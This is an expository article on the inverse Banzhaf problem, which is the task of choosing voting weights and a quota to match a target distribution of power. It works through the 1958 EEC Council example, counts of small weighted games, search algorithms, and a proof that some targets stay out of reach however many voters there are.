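# The inverse Banzhaf problem: choosing voting weights and a quota to produce a given distribution of power

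## Weights, power and the inverse problem

Many voting bodies give their members unequal numbers of votes. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, the member states of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) cast votes that depend on what they pay in, and for decades the Council of the European Union gave its large countries more votes than its small ones. A member's share of the votes can differ widely from its share of the influence. If one shareholder owns 51% of a company and another owns 49%, the first decides every vote that needs a simple majority, and the second has no influence on the result.

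Political scientists and game theorists measure this kind of influence with power indices. The Banzhaf index, one of the most widely used, is calculated from the voting weights and quota by counting how often each voter is decisive. In the inverse problem, a designer first decides what share of the power each member should have, then looks for weights and a quota that produce those shares or come as close as possible.

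### Games, weights and coalitions

A weighted voting game consists of n voters with non-negative weights w₁, …, wₙ and a positive quota q, and is usually written [q; w₁, …, wₙ]. Each voter votes yes or no on a proposal, with no abstentions, and the proposal passes when the weights of the yes voters add up to at least q. The terms "game" and "coalition" come from game theory. A coalition here is any set of voters, whether or not they have agreed on anything. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) avoid the word in *A Priori Voting Power* because it suggests an alliance. A coalition wins if the proposal passes when only its members vote yes, and loses otherwise.

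Voting power depends only on the list of winning coalitions, and very different weights can produce the same list. In [3; 2, 1, 1] the first voter wins together with either of the others, and the other two cannot win without the first. The same is true of [51; 50, 49, 1]. The two are therefore the same game, and the voter with 49 votes has no more power than the voter with 1.

Some real voting rules cannot be expressed with a single list of weights. Under the Treaty of Nice, a proposal in the 27-member EU Council needed 255 of 345 votes and the support of at least 14 states representing at least 62% of the EU's population. Kurz and Napel (2017), in *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem*, give this as an example of a rule that is not a weighted voting game. Such rules belong to the wider class of simple games. A simple game is any yes-or-no rule under which a proposal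 fails if nobody supports it, passes if everybody does, and never goes from passing to failing because it gains support.

Complete simple games lie between the two classes. Voter i is at least as useful as voter j if replacing j with i never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. A simple game is complete if this comparison ranks all the voters, with ties allowed. Every weighted voting game is complete, since a heavier voter can always replace a lighter one. Every complete game with at most five voters is weighted, but from six voters upwards some are not. For an example of a game that is not complete, suppose a committee has two northern and two southern members, and a proposal passes if both northerners or both southerners back it. Replacing a northerner with a southerner in the winning northern pair makes it lose, and so does replacing a southerner with a northerner in the southern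 pair. Neither a northerner nor a southerner is therefore at least as useful as the other.

### Counting swings

A swing for voter i is a coalition without i that loses, but wins once i joins. Write ηᵢ for the number of voter i's swings. The other n−1 voters can form 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, counting the empty one, and the two versions of the Banzhaf index are

$$\beta'_i=\frac{\eta_i}{2^{\,n-1}},\qquad\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\eta_i}{\eta_1+\eta_2+\dots+\eta_n}.$$

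The first, β′, is the absolute Banzhaf index. If all the other voters decide by independent flips of a fair coin, all coalitions of those voters are equally likely, so β′ᵢ is the probability that voter i's vote decides the outcome. The second, β, is the normalised Banzhaf index, where βᵢ is voter i's share of all the swings and the shares add up to 1.

The table below shows the full count for [3; 2, 1, 1], with voters A, B and C. Each entry gives a coalition of the other voters and its weight before and after the voter joins. Swings are in bold.

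| Voter | Coalitions of the other voters | Swings |
|---|---|---|
| A (weight 2) | nobody (0→2), **B (1→3)**, **C (1→3)**, **B and C (2→4)** | 3 |
| B (weight 1) | nobody (0→1), **A (2→3)**, C (1→2), A and C (3→4) | 1 |
| C (weight 1) | nobody (0→1), **A (2→3)**, B (1→2), A and B (3→4) | 1 |

The absolute indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. There are five swings in all, so the normalised indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Voter A holds half the votes and three fifths of the power.

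Lowering the quota to 2 gives a different game, [2; 2, 1, 1], in which A can win alone, but the Banzhaf indices stay the same. The two games are duals, meaning that a coalition wins in one exactly when the remaining voters would lose in the other. If a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one in one game, the same voter does so in the other game by joining everyone else outside that coalition. Each voter therefore has the same number of swings in both games. A designer's target distribution of power need not determine the rule completely, since the same shares can come from a rule that passes most proposals or from one that blocks most of them.

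The normalised index also doesn't show how much power the voters have in total. Three equal voters have a third each under both majority rule and unanimity, yet Felsenthal and Machover point out that each voter's absolute index is 1/2 under majority rule and only 1/4 under unanimity. They warn against using the normalised index to compare a voter's position under two different rules. A target expressed as shares likewise doesn't specify how much absolute power each voter should have.

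Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the Banzhaf measure to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, who published it in 1946. Penrose started from r, the probability that a voter ends up on the winning side. A voter without any influence is on the winning side half the time by luck, so in a 1952 booklet Penrose measured power as 2r − 1, which is zero for such a voter and equals the absolute Banzhaf index. Hardly anyone took up his work. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented the count in 1965 in an article called "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work", and his followers turned the counts into shares of the total.

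### A member with a vote and no power

The best-known example comes from the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A qualified majority required 12 of the 17 votes, according to *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council*, a table from CVCE, an archive on European integration. The game is [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

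Luxembourg could never change the outcome of a vote. Kurz (2012) explains why in *On the Inverse Power Index Problem*. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so their yes votes always added up to an even number, and Luxembourg's single vote would have mattered only if that sum were exactly 11. A voter with no swings is called a null voter. Luxembourg had one seventeenth of the votes but no power until the Community enlarged in 1973. Kurz and Napel write that apparently nobody noticed.

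However, the plain 12-vote rule applied only to proposals from the European Commission, the Community's executive. For other decisions, the 12 votes had to come from at least four members, so Luxembourg had one swing, as the fourth member joining Germany, France and Italy.

Kurz also works out what would have happened with a quota of 11:

| Member | Votes | Swings, quota 12 | Share, quota 12 | Swings, quota 11 | Share, quota 11 |
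|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 10 | 0.238 | 12 | 0.222 |
| Netherlands, Belgium (each) | 2 | 6 | 0.143 | 6 | 0.111 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.111 |
| All six together | 17 | 42 | 1 | 54 | 1 |

Lowering the quota by one vote, with every weight unchanged, raises Luxembourg's share of the power from zero to 1/9, the same as that of the Netherlands, which has twice as many votes. The Netherlands has six swings under either quota, so its chance of being decisive stays at 6/32, but its share of the power falls from 1/7 to 1/9 because Luxembourg and the three large members gain swings.

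Changing a weight can have equally odd effects. Kurz keeps the quota at 12 and gives the Netherlands a third vote. Belgium keeps its two votes, but its share of power drops from 0.143 to 0.063, which is now the same as Luxembourg's.

The distribution of power can change only when a shift in weights makes some coalition cross the quota. Kurz and Napel show this with three voters and a rule that requires more than 50% of the weight. If the weights shift from a third each to 49.9%, 48.1% and 2%, each voter still has a third of the power, because any two of them win together and no one wins alone. If another 0.2 percentage points move from the second voter to the first, the first voter becomes a dictator. Since n voters can form only a finite number of games, only finitely many power distributions are possible.

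Weight and power sometimes match closely. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that drafted the US constitution in 1787, feared that large states voting as blocs in the House of Representatives would have far more than their fair share of power. Felsenthal and Machover found that when the 13 original delegations vote as blocs, which gives the game [33; 10, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1], power is almost exactly proportional to weight.

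### The problem as a minimisation

Since power comes in steps, most targets have no exact solution, and the sensible request is for the closest game. Kurz and Napel write the inverse problem as

$$\min_{v\in\Gamma}\; d\big(\varphi(v),\,t\big).$$

Here t = (t₁, …, tₙ) is the target, the list of power shares that the designer wants. The designer chooses a game from the class Γ, which can be the weighted games, the complete games or all simple games. The function φ is a power index, and d is a distance between two lists of shares.

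The class of games matters because a larger class can contain a game whose power distribution is closer to the target, though its rule is harder to write down. For weighted voting games, another choice is whether to let the quota vary, since a treaty or statute may have already fixed it and left only the weights open.

The usual index here is the normalised Banzhaf index. The main alternative is the Shapley–Shubik index of 1954, which comes from the theory of bargaining over a fixed prize. It gives a swing in which a voter joins s others the weight s!(n−s−1)!/n!, whereas the Banzhaf index counts all swings alike. For [3; 2, 1, 1], the Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The two indices are often close, but in general they behave quite differently.

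The most common measure is the l₁ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between target and achieved shares, |β₁ − t₁| + … + |βₙ − tₙ|. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 when all the power goes to voters whose target is zero. Suppose that three voters should have 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the power. Weights in those proportions, as in [3; 2, 1, 1], give them 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, at a distance of 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2. No other three-voter game comes closer. Some authors use the largest single deviation instead, which can change which game is closest to the target.

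Choosing a dictator at random for each decision, with each voter's probability equal to their target share, hits every target exactly. Kurz and Napel mention such rules and note that people generally do not find them satisfactory. The inverse problem is about deterministic rules, which always give the same outcome for the same votes.

Leech (2002), in *Power Indices as an Aid to Institutional Design*, states the problem a little differently, as n equations in n unknowns. The quota is fixed, and the unknowns are the weights whose power indices equal the desired values. A single swing changes the absolute index by only 1/512 with ten voters and by about 0.00006 with fifteen, so Leech adopts the working assumption that larger bodies can reach any desired values. The assumption plainly fails for a council of six, as Luxembourg's jump from 0 to 1/9 shows.

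Kurz and Napel credit the political scientist Hannu Nurmi with first posing the problem, in 1982, as a question of institutional design and discussing why it matters. William Lucas described the basic approach to reaching a Banzhaf target in 1992. The earliest published step-by-step procedure is in Laruelle and Widgrén (1998). Their paper, *Is the allocation of voting power among EU states fair?*, found that the votes then in force in the EU Council did not distribute power fairly and offered a method for finding weights that would. As de Nijs and Wilmer (2012) explain in *Evaluation and Improvement of Laruelle-Widgrén Inverse Banzhaf Approximation*, the method starts with the target as the weights, computes the resulting power, lowers the weights of voters with too much power and raises those of voters with too little, and repeats. Some county boards in New York State were already choosing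 weights by their effect on power before any of this work was published.

### Where the targets come from

The inverse problem starts with a given target distribution of power. In practice, the target comes from a principle of fairness or an entitlement already agreed. In the IMF it would follow financial contributions, and Leech cites an entitlement of just over 17% for the United States and about 2% for India. For councils of states, the usual targets make each state's power proportional either to its population or to the square root of its population.

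Penrose proposed the square root rule in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind, for an assembly in which each country's representative votes as the majority at home does. The aim is to give every citizen, whatever their country, the same chance of deciding what the assembly does.

Take a constituency with an odd number of citizens, N = 2m + 1, who all vote by fair coin flips. One citizen's vote decides the result only if the other 2m split evenly. The probability of that is

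$$\binom{2m}{m}\frac{1}{2^{2m}}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi m}}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}},$$

where the first approximation uses Stirling's formula for factorials. With a million citizens the chance is about 1 in 1,250. With four million it is about 1 in 2,500, so four times the people means half the chance for each of them. To decide the assembly's vote, a citizen must be decisive at home and the representative must be decisive in the assembly. The two events are independent, so the citizen's overall chance is the home figure times the representative's absolute Banzhaf index. The home figure shrinks like 1/√N. For the product to be the same everywhere, the representative's index has to grow like √N.

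Penrose's square-root target applies to power, not weights. A council that gives its members votes in proportion to the square roots of their populations follows Penrose's rule only if their power is also proportional to their votes. Choosing weights and a quota that produce the target distribution of power is an inverse problem.

The weak spot in this argument is the assumption that each citizen votes as if by tossing a fair coin. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, stress that every power index depends on a statistical model of how people vote, even when it looks like a bare definition. Here a small change to the model has a huge effect. If each of a million citizens said yes with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, the chance of an even split would shrink by a factor of about 10⁸⁷. If instead the citizens of each country all had the same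 probability of voting yes, unknown in advance and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of an even split would be exactly 1/N, and equal influence would require power in proportion to population. So the two usual targets can both rest on the principle of equal influence for every citizen and differ only in what they assume about voters.

Defenders of the coin-toss assumption reply that it was never meant to predict how people vote. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal voting power to equality before the law. It describes what the rule itself grants, behind a veil of ignorance about voters' preferences. They also object to justifying the Shapley–Shubik index by assuming that voters share a common leaning, because this makes voters behave like identical clones. This is a fair defence of the Banzhaf index as a description of rules, but a less convincing reason to give the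 citizens of real countries a square-root target, since their influence depends on how their neighbours vote.

Once a designer has picked a target, the distance from it determines which rules count as good, and the results can be surprising. For the six founding members, with the 2010 populations that Kurz lists, the square-root target gives Germany 27.7% of the power, France 24.1%, Italy 23.6%, the Netherlands 12.4%, Belgium 10.0% and Luxembourg 2.1%. The 1958 rule is at a distance of 0.126 from this target, and the same weights with a quota of 11 are at 0.201. The 1958 rule ranks higher even though it left Luxembourg powerless, because zero is closer to 2.1% than the one ninth that Luxembourg gets with a quota of 11. The ranking is the same when the target is population shares, with distances of 0.337 and 0.428. A designer who thinks that no member should be a null voter has to add that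 as a separate condition, since the l₁ distance treats a share of zero like any other small error.

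## What complete lists of small games show

The number of possible games is finite, so a computer can list them all when there are only a few voters. A designer can then measure how far each game's power distribution is from the target and pick the closest, knowing that no better one exists.

Most lists count games as the same if they differ only in how the voters are named. For example, [2; 2, 1, 1] and [2; 1, 2, 1] differ only in which voter has weight 2, so they count as one game in these lists but as two in a labelled count.

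### Two, three and four voters

There are three weighted games with two voters, up to renaming the voters. In the first, one voter decides alone. In the second, both must agree. In the third, either voter can pass a proposal alone. The first game has the power distribution (1, 0), and the other two have (1/2, 1/2).

With three voters every simple game is weighted. Kurz (2020), in *Are weighted games sufficiently good for binary voting?*, lists the eight games, which have only four distributions between them:

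| Distribution | Games |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | [1; 1, 0, 0] |
| (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) | [2; 2, 1, 1], [3; 2, 1, 1] |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | [1; 1, 1, 0], [2; 1, 1, 0] |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | [1; 1, 1, 1], [2; 1, 1, 1], [3; 1, 1, 1] |

Duality explains most of the shared distributions, because dual games give every voter the same number of swings. If the weights are whole numbers that add up to W, the dual of a game with quota q has the same weights and the quota W − q + 1. A coalition wins in the dual when its opponents weigh at most q − 1, so the coalition must weigh at least W − q + 1. Duality pairs [2; 2, 1, 1] with [3; 2, 1, 1], and it pairs unanimity with the rule that lets any one voter pass a proposal. Majority rule, [2; 1, 1, 1], is its own dual, so it shares a distribution with unanimity only because both rules treat all three voters alike.

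Suppose a designer wants the shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The distance to (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2, compared with 0.33 for equal shares, 0.4 for (1/2, 1/2, 0) and 1 for (1, 0, 0). The best three-voter games are therefore [3; 2, 1, 1] and its dual, which give the second and third members equal power although the target gives the second 1.5 times as much as the third. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, every whole-number quota from 4 to 7 produces the shares (3/5, 1/5, 1/5). A quota of 3 or 8 leaves the third member with no power, and any other whole-number quota from 1 to 10 gives all three equal power.

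If two members with 0.1 of the power each replace the third member, the four-voter game [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] matches the new target distribution, (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), exactly.

There are 25 weighted games with four voters, up to renaming the voters, and they produce the twelve power distributions that Kurz lists in the 2012 paper on the inverse problem. Each quota in the table below gives a different game.

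| Distribution | Weights | Quotas |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (7/10, 1/10, 1/10, 1/10) | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 4 |
| (3/5, 1/5, 1/5, 0) | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| (1/2, 3/10, 1/10, 1/10) | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 5 |
| (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| (5/12, 1/4, 1/4, 1/12) | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 4, 5 |
| (2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5) | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 4 |
| (3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8) | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2, 5 |
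| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6) | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 4 |
| (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Four of these are the three-voter distributions with a null voter added. Three simple games with four voters are not weighted, including the committee of two northerners and two southerners described earlier. They add no new power distributions, since two of them give all four voters equal power and the third gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6), which weighted games also produce.

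Kurz worked out which target distributions are furthest from any achievable one when there are few voters. With two voters the worst target is (3/4, 1/4), which is at distance 1/2 from both achievable distributions. With three voters the worst distance is 2/5, reached by (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) among others. It is still 2/5 with four voters, but only (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and (3/4, 1/4, 0, 0) reach it. With a fifth voter, the game [5; 4, 1, 1, 1, 1] comes within 0.32 of the first of these, but the second remains hard to approximate however many null voters the designer adds.

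### How many games there are

The next table gives the known counts. The last column counts the different Banzhaf distributions of weighted games, ignoring the order of the shares.

| Voters | Weighted, up to renaming | Complete, up to renaming | Simple, up to renaming | Weighted, labelled | Distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 4 |
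| 4 | 25 | 25 | 28 | 148 | 12 |
| 5 | 117 | 117 | 208 | 3,285 | 57 |
| 6 | 1,111 | 1,171 | 16,351 | 244,156 | 555 |
| 7 | 29,373 | 44,313 | over 4.7 × 10⁸ | 66,291,589 | 14,720 |
| 8 | 2,730,164 | 16,175,188 | over 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 68,863,243,520 | 1,366,032 |
| 9 | 993,061,482 | 284,432,730,174 | over 2.7 × 10³⁶ | | |

The labelled counts follow from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of N-equivalence classes of threshold functions of exactly n variables*. The entry covers only games without null voters, so the total for four voters is a sum over every possible set of voters with power, which gives 4×1 + 6×2 + 4×9 + 96 = 148.

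Some publications mix the two kinds of count. In the 2012 paper, Kurz gives 166 simple games with four voters and 25 weighted ones, but the first figure is labelled and the second is up to renaming. Counted the same way, 25 out of 28 games are weighted up to renaming, or 148 out of 166 labelled. Kurz and Napel count all three classes up to renaming. Publications also differ on whether to include the two degenerate rules under which every proposal passes or every proposal fails. De Keijzer, Klos and Zhang (2014), in *Finding Optimal Solutions for Voting Game Design Problems*, include them, so they count ten games with three voters instead of eight.

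With three or more voters, the number of distributions is close to half the number of weighted games, roughly as one would expect if most games that share a distribution are duals of each other. As the number of voters grows, weighted games quickly become a tiny fraction of all simple games. Kurz found that this hardly limits the available distributions, at least when weighted games are compared with complete games. Sixty of the six-voter complete games are not weighted, and each has the same distribution as some weighted game.

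For example, suppose a proposal needs at least three supporters out of six, including voter 1 or voter 2. The winning coalitions {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6} together contain every voter once, so if the game had weights and a quota q, the six weights would total at least 2q. The losing coalitions {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} also contain every voter once, so the same total would have to be less than 2q. The game therefore can't be represented by weights and a quota. Yet voters 1 and 2 have 15 swings each and the others have 7 each, as in the weighted game [5; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

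With seven or eight voters, some complete games have power distributions that no weighted game has. Kurz found that the distance from each of these distributions to that of the nearest weighted game is at most 0.060 for seven voters and 0.057 for eight. A designer who considers only weighted games can therefore get within that much of the accuracy of the best complete game. The comparison doesn't cover simple games that are not complete, which are far more numerous.

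According to a comment in OEIS, a 2008 master's thesis by N. Tautenhahn was the first to document the nine-voter count. For several years the published figure was 989,913,344, which Kurz and Napel repeat. Kartak, Ripatti and colleagues (2014) then found 993,061,482 in *Minimal proper non-IRUP instances of the one-dimensional Cutting Stock Problem*. They were studying how to cut pieces of given lengths from standard rods with the least waste. Sets of pieces that fit on one rod behave like losing coalitions, so their list of cutting problems was also a list of games. In *Correction to "On minimum sum representations for weighted voting games"*, Kurz traced the 3,148,138 missing games to unchecked hard-disk operations. A rerun with checks confirmed the new total.

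*Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally* (De Keijzer, Klos and Zhang, 2012) attributes another error, wrong counts for six, seven and eight voters in an earlier thesis, to a bug in the program. Both errors were found because someone else had counted the same games by another method, which is a good reason to trust the present figures.

Nobody appears to have counted the weighted games with ten voters. In July 2026 the list in OEIS's *NP-equivalence classes of threshold functions of exactly n variables* still stopped at nine. Kartak and colleagues thought a better-tuned version of their program might be able to count the games for ten. The number of weighted games grew by a factor of 93 from seven voters to eight and by a factor of 364 from eight to nine. If the factor rises about fourfold again, there are roughly 1.4 trillion games with ten voters.

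### How the lists are made

De Keijzer and colleagues describe each game by its minimal winning coalitions, which are the winning coalitions that lose if any member leaves. These determine all the other winning coalitions. Running through all possible weights would be a poor way to list games, because every weighted game has infinitely many sets of weights.

Their method depends on an ordering in which one weighted game stands directly above another if it has the same minimal winning coalitions plus one more. They prove that every weighted game with at least one winning coalition stands directly above some other weighted game. This holds because the weights can be adjusted very slightly so that no two winning coalitions weigh the same. We can then take the weakest voter who has any power, find the lightest minimal winning coalition that includes this voter, and lower the voter's weight until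 that coalition falls just below the quota. That coalition then loses, while all the other minimal winning coalitions still win and no new one appears.

A program can therefore reach every weighted game by starting from the degenerate game in which no coalition wins and adding one coalition at a time. Call three voters A, B and C, from strongest to weakest. The first coalition can be A, AB or ABC. After A, the program can add B and then C, or it can add BC. After AB, it can add AC and then BC. Nothing can follow ABC. This gives three games with one added coalition, three with two and two with three, which is the full list of eight games for three voters.

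De Keijzer and colleagues show that in larger games the program needs to try only losing coalitions that would win with any extra member, and the coalitions left when the weakest members of these are removed. For each candidate, a linear program (a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy linear inequalities) checks whether the enlarged game can still be represented by weights. With four or more voters, some games stand above more than one other game, so the program also needs a rule for discarding duplicates.

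The running time grows roughly like 2 to the power n² + 2n. This is at most a polynomial in the length of the list, so any other method that lists every game can be faster only by a polynomial factor. Listing all simple games takes doubly exponential time, with 2ⁿ in the exponent.

To solve an inverse problem, the program calculates the Banzhaf index of each game it generates and keeps the one closest to the target distribution so far. A user can stop the program at any time and take the best game found. If the program runs to the end, that game is optimal. For up to eight voters, calculating the indices added at most 0.6% to the running time.

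De Keijzer and colleagues tried this on 1,000 random targets for each number of voters up to seven, measuring error by straight-line distance. The average error of the best game fell as the number of voters rose, though the error for the worst target at each size could be much larger. The true worst cases may be worse still, since 1,000 draws can easily miss them. The targets were also uniformly random, so the averages are a poor guide to the error for the kinds of target that real councils choose. With 15 voters, the search was already slow to find better games. Estimates of the computing time for a complete list with ten voters ranged from tens of years to thousands.

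Kurz starts from the larger class of complete games and then tests which of them have weights. Number the voters from strongest to weakest. The program records only the winning coalitions that would lose if a member left or gave way to a weaker voter, and the losing coalitions that would win if a member joined or gave way to a stronger one. A linear program then looks for weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0 and a quota q such that

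$$\sum_{i\in S}w_i\ \ge\ q\ \text{ for each winning } S,\qquad \sum_{i\in T}w_i\ \le\ q-1\ \text{ for each losing } T.$$

The game is weighted exactly when a solution exists. Requiring a gap of 1 between winning and losing coalitions doesn't rule out any weighted game, since multiplying all the weights and the quota by a large enough number creates that gap.

With nine voters, only about one complete game in 286 is weighted, so testing each one separately wastes nearly all the computation. Kurz therefore also tests partially built games. If no weights fit the coalitions chosen so far, the program skips every game it would have built from them. In one seven-voter example, after the program has chosen {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4, 6} and {1, 4, 5, 6, 7} as winning coalitions, solving a single linear program eliminates at least seven complete games.

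### Gaps between distributions

Some limits on what a game can achieve need no list at all. Let W be the number of winning coalitions and Wᵢ the number that contain voter i. Each swing for voter i is a pair of coalitions, with and without i, of which only the larger wins. The number of swings is therefore the number of winning coalitions with i minus the number without:

$$\eta_i \;=\; W_i-(W-W_i)\;=\;2W_i-W.$$

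So the swing counts in a game are either all even or all odd, depending on W. The 1958 European rule, for instance, gives counts of 10, 6 and 0. If two voters have different counts, the counts differ by at least 2. The total number of swings is largest under majority rule, which leads to the bound that Kurz gives for two voters with unequal power:

$$|\beta_i-\beta_j|\;\ge\;\frac{2}{(\lfloor n/2\rfloor+1)\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor+1}}.$$

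If two voters have unequal shares of power, those shares must differ by at least 1/3 in a three-voter game, 1/6 with four voters and 1/30 with six. No three-voter game can therefore match (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), because the last two shares differ by only 0.1. The six founders of the European Economic Community could not have matched their square-root target exactly either, because it puts France and Italy half a percentage point apart, and the minimum difference between unequal shares is about 3.3 points.

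Kurz gives a second bound, based on the pigeonhole principle. There are fewer than (n2ⁿ)ⁿ distributions for n voters. The cube of all lists of n numbers between 0 and 1 divides into exactly (n2ⁿ)ⁿ equal boxes with sides of 1/(n2ⁿ), so at least one box contains no distribution. The centre of that box differs from every distribution by at least 1/(n2ⁿ⁺¹) in some entry.

The argument has a weak point. Most lists in the cube don't add up to 1, so the empty box may not contain any target. Comparing volumes avoids this. The last share follows from the others, so the targets fill a region of volume 1/(n−1)! in n−1 dimensions. If each target had one of the M possible distributions within ε of it in every share, then M boxes with sides of 2ε would cover the region, and

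$$M\,(2\varepsilon)^{\,n-1}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{(n-1)!}.$$

For eight voters, the 1,366,032 distributions become at most 5.5 × 10¹⁰ when the order of the shares matters, and the inequality gives ε ≥ 0.0043. An error in one voter's share forces an equal total error in the others' shares, so some eight-voter target is at a distance of at least 0.0086 from every weighted game.

Both bounds shrink towards zero as n grows. The smallest possible difference between unequal shares is 1/315 for nine voters and 1/25,740 for fifteen. The bounds therefore do not rule out that a large enough body could come as close as the designer likes to any target.

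Kurz used complete lists of the weighted games with six to nine voters to plot the shares of the two most powerful voters in each game. The games cluster in some parts of the plot, while other parts are empty even though the definition of a share allows points there. If a target's two largest shares fall in an empty part, no game comes close to that target. A target in a crowded part may still have no close match, because a game that matches its two largest shares can miss the rest.

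Some gaps in the plot close as the number of voters grows. With four voters, no game gives its strongest member a share between 7/10 and 1. But if a proposal needs the strongest member and any one other, that member's share is 15/19 with five voters and 255/263 with nine, so the gap next to dictatorship fills in. Other gaps remain at all four sizes. Kurz suspected that part of the plot stays empty however large n becomes, but warned that a proof might be very hard to find.

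## Proof that some targets stay out of reach

Alon and Edelman (2010) proved in *The inverse Banzhaf problem* that adding voters does not bring every target within reach, even though a larger body has far more possible rules and unequal shares can lie closer together. For example, no game, however many voters it has, comes close to giving one voter three quarters of the power, a second voter one quarter, and everybody else nothing.

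A practical problem motivated the search for such a result. Methods that adjust the weights step by step seemed to work well, but nobody could tell when one had converged, because no theory gave the smallest distance from the target that any game could achieve.

### The theorem

Call voters 1 to k the major voters and the rest the minor voters. Suppose that in a simple game v the minor voters together have at most a share ε of the power, where ε is less than 1/(k+1). Then there is a simple game v′ in which every minor voter is a null voter and

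$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\beta_i(v)-\beta_i(v')\big|\;\le\;\frac{(2k+1)\,\varepsilon}{1-(k+1)\,\varepsilon}+\varepsilon .$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of voters n. However many minor voters there are, a game in which they together hold very little power has almost the same distribution as some game among the k major voters alone. Games with k voters have only finitely many possible distributions, so the distribution of every such larger game must be close to one of these.

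Alon and Edelman work out the case k = 2 and ε = 0.01, where the bound is 0.05/0.97 + 0.01, or about 0.0615, just under 1/16. A game with only two voters either has a dictator or splits power equally. So if two members of a large body hold 99% of the power, either one of them is close to being a dictator or their shares are nearly equal, differing by at most about 5 percentage points.

### The proof

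The proof turns v into v′ by changing the result for a few coalitions, then shows that so few changes can't move the power shares far.

For a fixed set A of major voters who vote yes, the m = n − k minor voters can vote in 2ᵐ ways, which gives a slice of 2ᵐ coalitions that contain the same major voters. The minor voters affect the outcome within a slice exactly when the slice is mixed, meaning that it contains both winning and losing coalitions.

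A slice can be pictured as a cube in m dimensions. Each corner is a coalition, and an edge connects two corners that differ by one minor voter. A swing for a minor voter is an edge with a winning coalition at one end and a losing coalition at the other. The edge-isoperimetric inequality, a standard result about cubes, gives the least possible number of such edges. Any set F of corners has at least

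$$|F|\,\big(m-\log_2|F|\big)$$

edges leading out of it. If F contains no more than half the corners, the bracket is at least 1, so at least |F| edges lead out. Applied to the winning corners or the losing corners, whichever are fewer, this means that a slice has at least as many minor-voter swings as it has coalitions on its smaller side.

This last statement also has a short direct proof. Take any winning corner x and any losing corner y. Walk from x to y by going through the minor voters in a fixed order, adding or removing each one on which the two coalitions differ. At some point the walk must cross an edge from a win to a loss. When it changes voter j, the voters before j already match y and those after j still match x. Knowing the edge therefore leaves m − 1 yes-or-no choices open in x and y, so at most 2ᵐ⁻¹ pairs have walks that cross a given edge from win to loss. If there are a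 winning corners and b losing ones, there are ab pairs, and hence at least ab/2ᵐ⁻¹ edges between wins and losses. The larger of a and b is at least 2ᵐ⁻¹, so the number of these edges is at least the smaller of a and b.

We then round each slice, making all its coalitions win if most of them already do, and making them all lose otherwise. The minor voters have no power in the resulting game v′. Adding a major voter to A can't reduce the number of winning coalitions in the slice, so extra support still never turns a win into a loss in v′.

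Let η be the total number of swings in v. The minor voters have at most εη of them. In each slice, rounding changes at most as many coalitions as there are minor-voter swings. Summing over the slices, rounding changes at most εη coalitions in total.

For each voter i, every coalition has exactly one partner that differs from it only in whether i is a member, so changing the result for one coalition changes voter i's swing count by at most 1. Each of the k major voters therefore gains or loses at most εη swings. The minor voters lose all their swings, of which they had at most εη in total, so the total number of swings changes by at most (k+1)εη. Because ε is less than 1/(k+1), some swings must remain, so rounding cannot have made every coalition win or every coalition lose.

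The last step converts counts into shares. For each major voter,

$$\big|\beta_i(v')-\beta_i(v)\big|\;\le\;\frac{(k+1)\,\varepsilon\,\beta_i(v)+\varepsilon}{1-(k+1)\,\varepsilon}.$$

Summing this over the k major voters, whose shares total at most 1, gives the first term of the theorem. The minor voters' lost power is the final ε.

*The inverse problem for power distributions in committees* (Kurz, 2014) simplifies this last step. It first divides the new swing counts by the old total, which adds an error of at most kε, and then corrects the total, which adds at most (k+1)ε. Together with the minor voters' share, the bound becomes (2k+2)ε, which is always smaller than the original. Kurz also shows that rounding a weighted game produces another weighted game. The major voters keep their weights, the minor voters get weight zero, and the quota needs adjusting.

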